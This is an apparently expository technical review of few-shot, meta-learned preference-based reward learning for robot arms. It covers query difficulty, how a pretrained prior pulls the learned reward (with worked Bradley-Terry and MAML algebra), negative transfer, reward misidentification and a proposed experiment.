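In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, the user often couldn't see any difference between the two clips in a query chosen by disagreement. Suppose two 25-step clips differ only in a slight bend of the wrist. One reward model in the ensemble gives the first clip 0.1 more reward per step than the second, and another model gives it 0.1 less. Over 25 steps, each difference adds up to 2.5, so one model predicts a 92% chance that the person will prefer the first clip, and the other predicts 8%. The program selects the pair because the models disagree strongly,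 even though the clips look the same to a person.

A correct answer is valuable because it would prove one of the models wrong, but if the person can only guess, the answer contains no information. The disagreement rule measures how much the models differ without considering whether a person can tell which is right. This problem doesn't show up with synthetic labels, because a program can tell apart two totals that differ by a millionth.

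A pretrained reward can make the queries easier to answer by changing what the robot does. Near the end of training on Window Close, a query from the few-shot method showed one closed window and one open window, while PEBBLE's query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Halfway through Door Close, the few-shot method's query compared a fully closed door with an open one, while PEBBLE's showed a door that was at best partly closed. Hejna and Sadigh think the pretrained reward steers the robot toward objects, so its attempts end in visibly different ways. On Reacher, which has no object to move, they found no significant difference in query difficulty between the two methods.

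The prior may also affect which pairs the program selects. If small changes in arm position made little difference to the reward in the earlier tasks, the pretrained models should all predict that they make little difference in the new one. Disagreement between the models would then be mostly about things that varied between tasks, such as where an object should end up. Hejna and Sadigh didn't test this effect separately from the change in the robot's behaviour.

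Other researchers have tried to make queries easier directly. *CRED* (2026) generates queries using counterfactual reasoning and changes to the environment. In a user study with six queries per task, participants found its queries easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from other methods. The researchers then used the learned rewards on physical robots.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts from the user's own demonstrations of the task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. It works out which features of the task the demonstrations taught well, which they left unclear and which are irrelevant. The prior over feature weights keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, is flat for the unclear ones and puts the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. Each query comes with an explanation that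 directs the user's attention to the unclear features.

The method builds this attention into the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing each trajectory's total reward with

β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, w is the weight the person gives it, and β is how much attention they pay to it. Suppose trajectory A scores 2 points more than B for avoiding the laptop and 1 point less for avoiding the person. Someone who attends to both features equally will prefer A with 73% probability, and the answer gives little information about the weight on distance from the person. If they attend only to that distance, they will prefer B with 73% probability, and the answer is direct evidence about that uncertain weight.

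In simulation, the informed prior improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and using both worked better than using either alone. The method can learn from few answers partly because its reward is a weighted sum of features from a known list. Hejna and Sadigh's neural network doesn't need such a list, but it has to learn much more.

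### Results on a real Franka arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tested two tasks on a physical Franka arm. In Reach, the arm has to move its gripper to an unknown goal, and in Block Push, it has to push a five-centimetre block to an unknown goal. The table shows the average distance in metres from the goal at the end of an attempt.

| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|
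| Reach, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Reach, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| Block Push, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 | 0.050 |
| Block Push, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.050 |

The few-shot method's average error was between a third and two-thirds lower than PEBBLE's in all four cases, but it was always above the paper's threshold for success. In Reach, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the goal, more than twice the permitted 2.5. Some individual attempts may have succeeded, especially at the second pushing goal, where the average error was only 6 millimetres above the threshold.

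No person answered queries in these tests. The policies learned in simulation from 200 synthetic labels for Reach and 2,000 for Block Push, then controlled the real arm. The reward models were also pretrained in simulation, with 6,000 labels for each of 75 reaching goals and 20,000 for each of 16 pushing goals, one of which was set aside for validation.

The remaining error could come from the learned reward, the policy or the move from simulation to hardware. Inaccurate position estimates seem to have contributed to it in Block Push. Both methods did better at the second goal, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

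Wang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation, then moved them to a real Kinova Jaco arm. Their method used human labels from the source tasks but none from the target task. It stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10, while an adapted version of cross-task preference alignment succeeded in 2 and 1 of 10 attempts, respectively. These hardware results are more convincing, but they measure how well labels transfer. The robot never had to adapt to a person's answers about the new task.

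### Newer studies with people

Of the newer studies discussed here that use human participants or real-robot recordings, only the rerun by Wang and colleagues adapts a meta-learned reward. Its annotators were graduate students and staff who had already worked with robot manipulation, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with novices.

Studies of other kinds of preference learning have included less experienced users. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), which learns features from the actions users take while exploring what a robot can do, included a preference study with 42 students from one university. Their median familiarity with robotics was 3 on a scale from 1 to 9.

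*FLoRA* (2025) may be the method most similar to few-shot adaptation. It starts from a reward model for a behaviour the robot already knows and adjusts the style of that behaviour. For example, a four-legged robot that follows a person can learn to stay on the person's right. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small low-rank addition to them, so that the robot doesn't forget the original task. It often needs fewer than 100 preferences. Adjusting style is a smaller change than learning to open a drawer after practising on windows, because the original reward already describes most of the task.

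For *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected human comparisons of 239 to 325 pairs of recordings from a real Franka arm for each of four tasks. They found that asking which attempt is better overall can be ambiguous. When the robot plates a slice of toast, for example, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators therefore judged each pair on several separate criteria, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating.

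The form of the question can matter a lot, as it did in the toast task. With 295 overall judgments, the robot failed all 20 attempts. With 1,492, it succeeded only 10% of the time. With 295 pairs judged on about five criteria each, for a similar total of 1,477 answers, it succeeded 70% of the time. Each answer also took less time, because the annotator watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. Torne and colleagues found that this made each answer about 1.85 times faster, so judging a pair on five criteria took about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall judgment.

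The method has a strong prior of its own, since its reward model and policy both started from large pretrained models. It also learned from 148 human demonstrations of the toast task. But the comparison with overall judgments used the same pretrained models and policy training method, so the large difference in success probably comes from the questions. Hejna and Sadigh's budgets count every query equally, but this evidence suggests that the number of answers a robot needs also depends on what people are asked to judge.

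## Whether the prior pulls the learned reward toward the pretraining tasks

When a person answers only a few queries, the prior determines most of the learned reward. This reduces the number of queries needed, but it could also carry over behaviors from the pretraining tasks that the new task doesn't require. Hejna and Sadigh believe they saw this once, when their robot was learning to close a door.

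When answers are few, any informative prior pulls the estimate toward itself. A little algebra establishes this and the conditions under which the pull makes the learned reward worse than one trained from scratch. There is only thin evidence that this has happened to a meta-learned robot reward.

### How many answers it takes to overrule a prior

In the earlier example, the reward model has a single weight ψ, and the reward is ψ times the distance a drawer moves outward. Suppose the pretraining tasks mostly involved opening things, so the prior on ψ is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance σ². The person now wants the drawer closed. In every query, the drawer moves one unit further out in one clip than in the other, and the person always picks the clip where it moves out less.

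The Bradley-Terry model gives each such answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(ψ)). The most probable ψ after n answers maximises the logarithm of the prior plus the logarithms of the answers' probabilities:

−(ψ − 2)² / (2σ²) − n log(1 + exp(ψ))

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

ψ = 2 − nσ² / (1 + exp(−ψ))

Every answer adds a term to the sum, while the prior contributes only one, so the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate. The estimate reaches zero when nσ² / 2 = 2, or n = 4/σ², where n is the number of answers and σ² is the prior's variance. Reversing the sign of the reward therefore takes more than 4 answers if the variance is 1, and more than 16 if it is 0.25.

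The table shows the probability that the fitted model assigns to the person's actual choice. The last column uses a neutral prior, which favours neither opening nor closing.

| Unanimous answers | Mean 2, variance 1 | Mean 2, variance 0.25 | Mean 0, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 14% | 60% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 66% |
| 4 | 50% | 23% | 74% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% | 81% |
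| 16 | 79% | 50% | 88% |

With the neutral prior, one answer is enough to get the direction right. But that prior would not help predict the choice of someone who wants the drawer open, whereas either of the other two priors would predict it with 88% probability before their first answer.

If the person sometimes errs, whether the answers outweigh the prior depends on how many more go against it than with it. With 10% errors, this difference grows by 0.8 per query on average, so reaching 16 takes about 20 queries. Clearer queries reduce the number of answers needed, by half if the clips differ by two units instead of one.

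A variance of 0.25 is a very strong assumption. It implies that only about one task in 32,000 has a negative ψ, compared with one in 44 for a variance of 1. Ten pretraining tasks are too few to support either figure, so a narrow prior learned from them is probably overconfident.

### When the pull does harm

A pull toward the wrong value can still improve the estimate, because an estimate based on a few answers alone is often badly wrong too. The simplest case is one in which the answers measure the weight directly, with some random error. Let v be the variance of the estimate from the answers alone, and D the distance between the prior's mean and the correct weight. Combining the prior with the answers reduces the expected squared error if

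D² < v + 2σ²

With few answers, v is large and even a poor prior helps. If σ² is 1 and v is 4, the prior's mean can be off by up to 2.4 and still help. When v falls to 0.1, the limit is 1.4. The same prior can therefore help after ten answers and hurt after a hundred, although the added error is small by then because the answers far outweigh the prior. The same trade-off applies to comparisons, which measure a weight less directly.

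### What a few gradient steps amount to

Hejna and Sadigh's reward model starts from weights learned with MAML and has no explicit Gaussian prior. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed when such starting weights are equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Their result makes precise the comparison that Xu, Ratner and colleagues drew for rewards learned from demonstrations.

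With one weight φ, suppose the loss on the new task is ½h(φ − φ\*)². Here φ\* is the weight that fits the new data best, and h is the curvature, which says how sharply the loss rises away from φ\*. Each gradient step of size α removes a fraction αh of the remaining distance. After k steps from the starting weight θ,

φₖ = φ\* + (1 − αh)ᵏ (θ − φ\*)

A Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance q also gives an estimate between θ and φ\*. The two estimates are the same if

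q = ((1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1) / h

More or larger steps therefore correspond to a wider prior. If αh is 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the original distance and 40 steps leave 1.5%. If αh is 0.01, 40 steps still leave 67%. If the answers give no information about a weight, h is zero and the weight keeps its pretrained value.

Grant and colleagues also point out that learning the step sizes means learning the prior's width in each direction. Hejna and Sadigh's version of MAML learns the step sizes, so it can learn large steps for weights that had to change between pretraining tasks and small steps for weights that suited all of them. The small steps correspond to a narrow prior, which would tend to keep those weights near their pretrained values even when a new task requires them to change.

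The equivalence is exact for linear regression with squared error. For other models, it holds approximately near a minimum of the loss, where the loss is close to quadratic. In a neural network, a few gradient steps keep the weights near their starting values, but the result need not be the most probable setting under any prior one could write down. The prior's width also depends on h, which comes from the new task's data, whereas a true prior is fixed before the data arrive.

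The theory fits comparisons less well than regression, because the cross-entropy loss isn't quadratic. If all the answers agree, the loss also has no minimum, since it keeps falling as ψ goes to minus infinity.

Bayes' rule adds up the evidence, so a hundred answers count a hundred times as much as one. Hejna and Sadigh instead average the loss over the answers. From ψ = 2, one step of size 1 therefore lowers ψ to 1.12 whether the person has given one answer or a hundred unanimous ones. Taking more steps weakens the prior's pull, but collecting more answers alone does not. With a step size of 0.1, ψ crosses zero on the 29th step, but with 0.01 it takes about 290.

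Hejna and Sadigh switch to ordinary training after 40 such steps, which lets the answers override a prior that contradicts them. But training stops once the model reproduces 95% of the answers, so any part of the prior they haven't contradicted can remain largely unchanged.

### The Door Close experiment

Priors have hurt reward learning in other settings. In navigation experiments by Xu, Ratner and colleagues, ordinary pretraining did worse than starting from random weights. Separately, a deliberately reversed prior slowed a residual reward model on Door Unlock. Only one experiment gives direct evidence on meta-learned rewards that a person adapts with comparisons.

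In that experiment, an expert gave 100 answers per policy while the robot learned to close a door. The pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle before closing the door, although the arm can close it by simply slamming into it. PEBBLE, which had no prior, made more progress on this task than on the other Meta-World task with human answers, and Hejna and Sadigh think this shortcut is the likely reason. They cite the experiment as a case in which pretraining "over-regularized" the reward model, or held it too close to the starting weights.

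The result isn't negative transfer. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports final success rates of 95% with the prior and 75% for PEBBLE. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the summary is a secondary source and wrongly describes Window Close as opening a window. But Hejna and Sadigh themselves credit PEBBLE with only "non-trivial progress". If the prior did pull the reward toward grasping, it seems to have changed how the robot closed the door without making it fail more often.

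Even that much is uncertain, because Hejna and Sadigh trained two policies per method and don't report how often the robots grasped or slammed. PEBBLE's progress shows that Door Close is fairly easy without a prior, but not that the pretrained robot would have done better without one.

The pull might also be desirable. Meta-World counts a closed door as a success however it closed, but the door's owner may well want the robot to use the handle. The prior would then supply a preference the owner holds but the benchmark doesn't measure. Hejna and Sadigh scored the expert's answers by their agreement with the benchmark's reward, so we can't tell which behaviour the expert preferred.

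The prior contains no information about the particular person giving feedback. It presumably favours closing the door by its handle because of how programmers wrote the rewards and scripted policies for the earlier tasks, and it would be the same for someone whose door handle has wet paint on it. If the robot always reaches for the handle, its clips may never show it slamming the door, so the person can't choose that option.

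### How far the target tasks were from the pretraining tasks

Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adaptation when a task is far outside the pretraining distribution. They didn't test this, and their six Meta-World target tasks were not very far from it. They used a slightly modified version of ML10, the benchmark's standard split. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the official documentation, the designers chose ML10's training tasks to be similar in structure to its test tasks.

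Kapnadak and colleagues, the students who generated data with Hejna and Sadigh's code, list ten pretraining tasks: Door Open, Window Open, Drawer Close, Button Press Topdown, Reach, Push, Sweep, Pick Place, Basketball and Peg Insert Side. The original set may have differed a little, but the news summary mentions three of the same tasks. The table compares each target task with the most similar one on the students' list.

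| Target task | Most similar pretraining task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | Window Open | Opposite direction |
| Door Close | Door Open | Opposite direction |
| Drawer Open | Drawer Close | Opposite direction |
| Button Press | Button Press Topdown | Direction of the press |
| Sweep Into | Sweep | Where the object should go |
| Door Unlock | Door Open | A lock instead of a handle |

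If the list is right, the reward model had already learned about the same kind of object in five of the six cases. In three of them the object had to move the other way. These cases may not need the reversal in the one-weight example. The list contains both opening and closing tasks, so MAML could leave the direction to be set by the new answers. In nearly all the tasks, the gripper must first reach an object or its handle. The theory therefore predicts a pull toward approaching and grasping things, and much less toward opening them. This fits Hejna and Sadigh's account of Door Close.

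Door Unlock, which the robot learned from a few hundred synthetic labels, is the best evidence that the prior can help with a less familiar object. But unlocking still means bringing the gripper to part of a door and moving that part. None of the target tasks rewards the robot for, for example, avoiding contact or throwing something.

PEBBLE wouldn't automatically do better on a task far from the pretraining tasks either. With 100 answers, both methods might fail, the meta-learned model because its prior is wrong and PEBBLE because it has no prior. Training from scratch might do better only with thousands of answers, which is more than most people would give.

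### Negative transfer outside robotics

Researchers have measured the effect of distance more carefully in other fields. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) defines negative transfer as the error of a model with a learned prior minus the error of a model trained only on the target task, so a positive value means that the prior increased the error.

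In experiments on artificial data sets, some features predicted the outcome in the source tasks without causing it. A single prior shared by all tasks produced more negative transfer the further the target task was from the source tasks. MAML's predictions also got worse as that distance grew.

Their alternative gives each task its own prior. The prior for the weights of task t is

φₜ ~ N(θ + Wzₜ, σ²I)

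where θ is the shared centre, zₜ is a task embedding and W is a learned matrix that turns the embedding into a shift of the centre. When the embeddings described the causal mechanism of each task, this prior helped at every distance tested. When they described correlations, it did best on targets close to the source tasks and then deteriorated. The experiment gave the program the target's correct embedding, however, which a robot on a new task wouldn't have.

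The results with medical records from the UK Biobank were less clear-cut. The target tasks were to predict diseases that were not in the source tasks. Meta-learning generally did a little better than no transfer. The table shows the scores for one of the four targets, heart attacks. Each score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it.

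| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 0.704 |
| MAML | 0.701 |
| Task-specific priors, embeddings from the reference data | 0.705 to 0.714 |
| Task-specific priors, embeddings inferred from a simulated expert's answers | 0.677 to 0.693 |

MAML's deficit is well within the variation between runs. The last row suggests a more serious problem, which is that a task-specific prior can be worse than none if the program misplaces the new task. In a related result, Mäkinen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the task-specific prior causes no more negative transfer than the shared one if the error in locating the target is small enough compared with the target's distance from the source tasks.

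In these experiments, models predict labels from fixed data, and no robot gathers experience under a learned reward. The results make negative transfer on distant robot tasks more plausible, but they can't show how distant a task would have to be for it to occur.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

A reward model can pick up a bias from its training data even without meta-learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models from scratch on 52,326 synthetic comparisons per task. The models predicted unseen comparisons very well, but policies trained with the learned rewards often failed.

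| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are equal in front of the face, but behind the head the signed distance becomes negative, and the robot earned more reward for moving the spoon there than for feeding the person. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin.

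The policies failed because of the learned rewards, not the policy training. In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher total learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward. For reaching, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and velocities, greatly improved the reaching policy.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates such errors to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. In the standard example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and some agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

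Tien and colleagues' reward models had no earlier tasks, so none of this directly shows a pull toward pretraining tasks. But it suggests how a pretrained model could come to favour the handle. If every successful clip of a door shows the gripper on the handle, a reward for holding the handle predicts the labels almost as well as a reward for moving the door. The hand-written rewards may also have given the robot credit for approaching the handle, in which case the model learned the earlier tasks correctly but what it learned doesn't suit the new one. Distinguishing these explanations would require inspecting the pretraining labels.

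The same results suggest that a reward trained from scratch can also be biased. It carries no bias from earlier tasks, but it can still learn the wrong feature from the new task, especially when it is trained on few answers.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* comes closer to the question because it trains one reward model on several robot tasks and then uses it on a new one. Its introductory example is a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every query, colour explains the answers just as well as size, and the learned reward fails when the colours are swapped. The experiments compare only reward models trained on several tasks, so they don't show whether one trained on the new task alone would do better.

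Camera images provide even more irrelevant features. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models trained on large robot data sets tend to depend on appearance and give wrong scores when the same task looks different. This would also pull the learned reward toward the training data, but toward how the scenes looked rather than what the robot had to do.

### Possible remedies

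One remedy is to pretrain on more varied tasks. These would need to include doors that some policies push and others pull by the handle, with rewards that sometimes favour pushing and sometimes pulling. Ninety more tasks that begin with grasping a handle would only make the prior narrower. In the one-weight example, widening the variance from 0.25 to 1 reduces the number of answers needed to reverse the prior from 17 to 5. But the wider prior also gives less protection against mistaken answers. If the person does want the drawer open, a single wrong answer lowers the predicted probability of their true preference from 88% to 77% under the wider prior, but only to 86% under the narrow one.

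The prior can also depend on the task, as it does in Mäkinen and colleagues' method, which finds the new task's embedding by asking an expert which of two source tasks it resembles more. A robot could ask whether closing this door is more like closing a drawer or opening a door. One such answer might save several comparisons of clips, but the question is hard because closing a door involves the same object as opening it and the same kind of motion as closing a drawer. Choosing by object could strengthen the habit of using the handle. A poorly placed embedding can hurt performance, as the scores for heart attacks show.

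The robot could also abandon the prior when it fits badly. It should test the fit using predictions it makes before each answer arrives, because a large network can fit eight answers after seeing them, with almost any prior. With the narrow prior from the drawer example, the model gives the person's first three answers probabilities of 12%, 14% and 17%, updating after each one. The product of these probabilities is 0.003, while a model that always predicts 50% would score 0.125, 43 times higher. Three answers therefore provide strong evidence against the prior, although ordinary updating would need 17 answers to overcome it.

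A program could make the switch gradually by starting with odds of nine to one in favour of the pretrained model and multiplying them by the ratio of the two models' predictions after each answer. After those three answers, the neutral model would hold about 83% of the weight. This works only if the queries expose the error. If both clips always show the robot grasping the handle, the pretrained model may predict every answer correctly while still assigning too much reward to the grasp.

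Training a second reward model from scratch alongside the first would help to find such queries. Hejna and Sadigh's ensemble contains three pretrained models, but all three learned from the same ten tasks and probably share biases that comparing them with each other can't reveal. Pairs of clips on which the pretrained and scratch-trained models disagree could expose those biases. With few answers, though, much of this disagreement would come from the second model's random starting weights. The comparison would also need clips of other ways to close the door. A second policy could supply them, but this would require more practice.

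Asking for reasons gets more information out of each answer. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, the person adds a short explanation, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns the explanation into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

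φ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ + φ⊥

The loss requires the part along ψ to account for the answer, so that when a person mentions size, the model doesn't learn a reward for colour. One version also pushes the rewards from φ⊥ to be equal for the two clips. The paper reports up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when features such as colour change, and up to twice their policy performance on new tasks. For the door, a reason such as "because it closed quietly" would show that the handle was only a means to an end.

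Xu, Sun and colleagues use an older technique, potential-based reward shaping, that limits what a wrong prior can do. They add to the task's reward R a term that depends only on how a score Φ changes between states:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 1 with the gripper at the handle and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1, the robot gains 1 point on arrival and loses it on leaving, so grasping brings no lasting advantage. A poor Φ can slow learning, but the best policy under R′ is still the best policy under R. In *Beyond Pixels*, R is a success signal. A robot that learns only from comparisons has no such signal and would have to learn R from the person's answers, so it would again have the original problem of too few answers.

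### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary the distance between the pretraining tasks and the target task. Choosing targets that are further and further away isn't enough, because distant tasks may also be harder. It would be better to keep the target fixed and change the pretraining tasks as well. For Door Close, the sets could be:

- the same door with other starting positions
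- opening doors and closing drawers by their handles
- the same tasks, with half of the policies pushing instead of grasping
- tasks without doors, drawers or handles, such as sweeping and stacking

The baseline trained from scratch should be the full PEBBLE algorithm, including its exploration phase. Every method should get the same number of queries per session and the same amount of practice, with total budgets from about 25 answers to several thousand. Testing only one budget could mislead, because a prior might beat the baseline at 50 answers and fall behind it at 1,000. Such a prior would be wrong in some respect but still useful to a person with little time. Negative transfer at a realistic budget would be a stronger result, especially if it grew with the new task's distance from the pretraining tasks.

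Success rates alone would not show the behavior Hejna and Sadigh describe in Door Close. The researchers should also record how often the gripper touches the handle before the door moves, and how fast the door is moving when it shuts. They could then test the reward model directly by scoring staged clips: a grasp that closes the door, a slam that closes it, and a grasp that leaves it open. If the grasp that leaves the door open scores higher than the slam, the model rewards grasping the handle even when the door doesn't close.

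Tien and colleagues' methods would help explain the result. They check whether a learned reward scores the policy trained on it above one trained on the true reward, and they map which inputs change the reward most. They also measure how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reward model's training data.

The experiment needs two simulated teachers to distinguish a harmful pull from a helpful one. One would prefer a gentle close by the handle, and the other would prefer the fastest close, however rough. Both would use the same pretrained weights and the same door. If the prior reduces the number of answers needed from the first teacher and increases the number needed from the second, the pull is real, and whether it helps depends on the teacher's preference. The same comparison with people would require asking them, before they see any clips, how they want the door closed.

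Two runs per method would be too few to reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points, the size reported for Door Close. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 16 runs per method.
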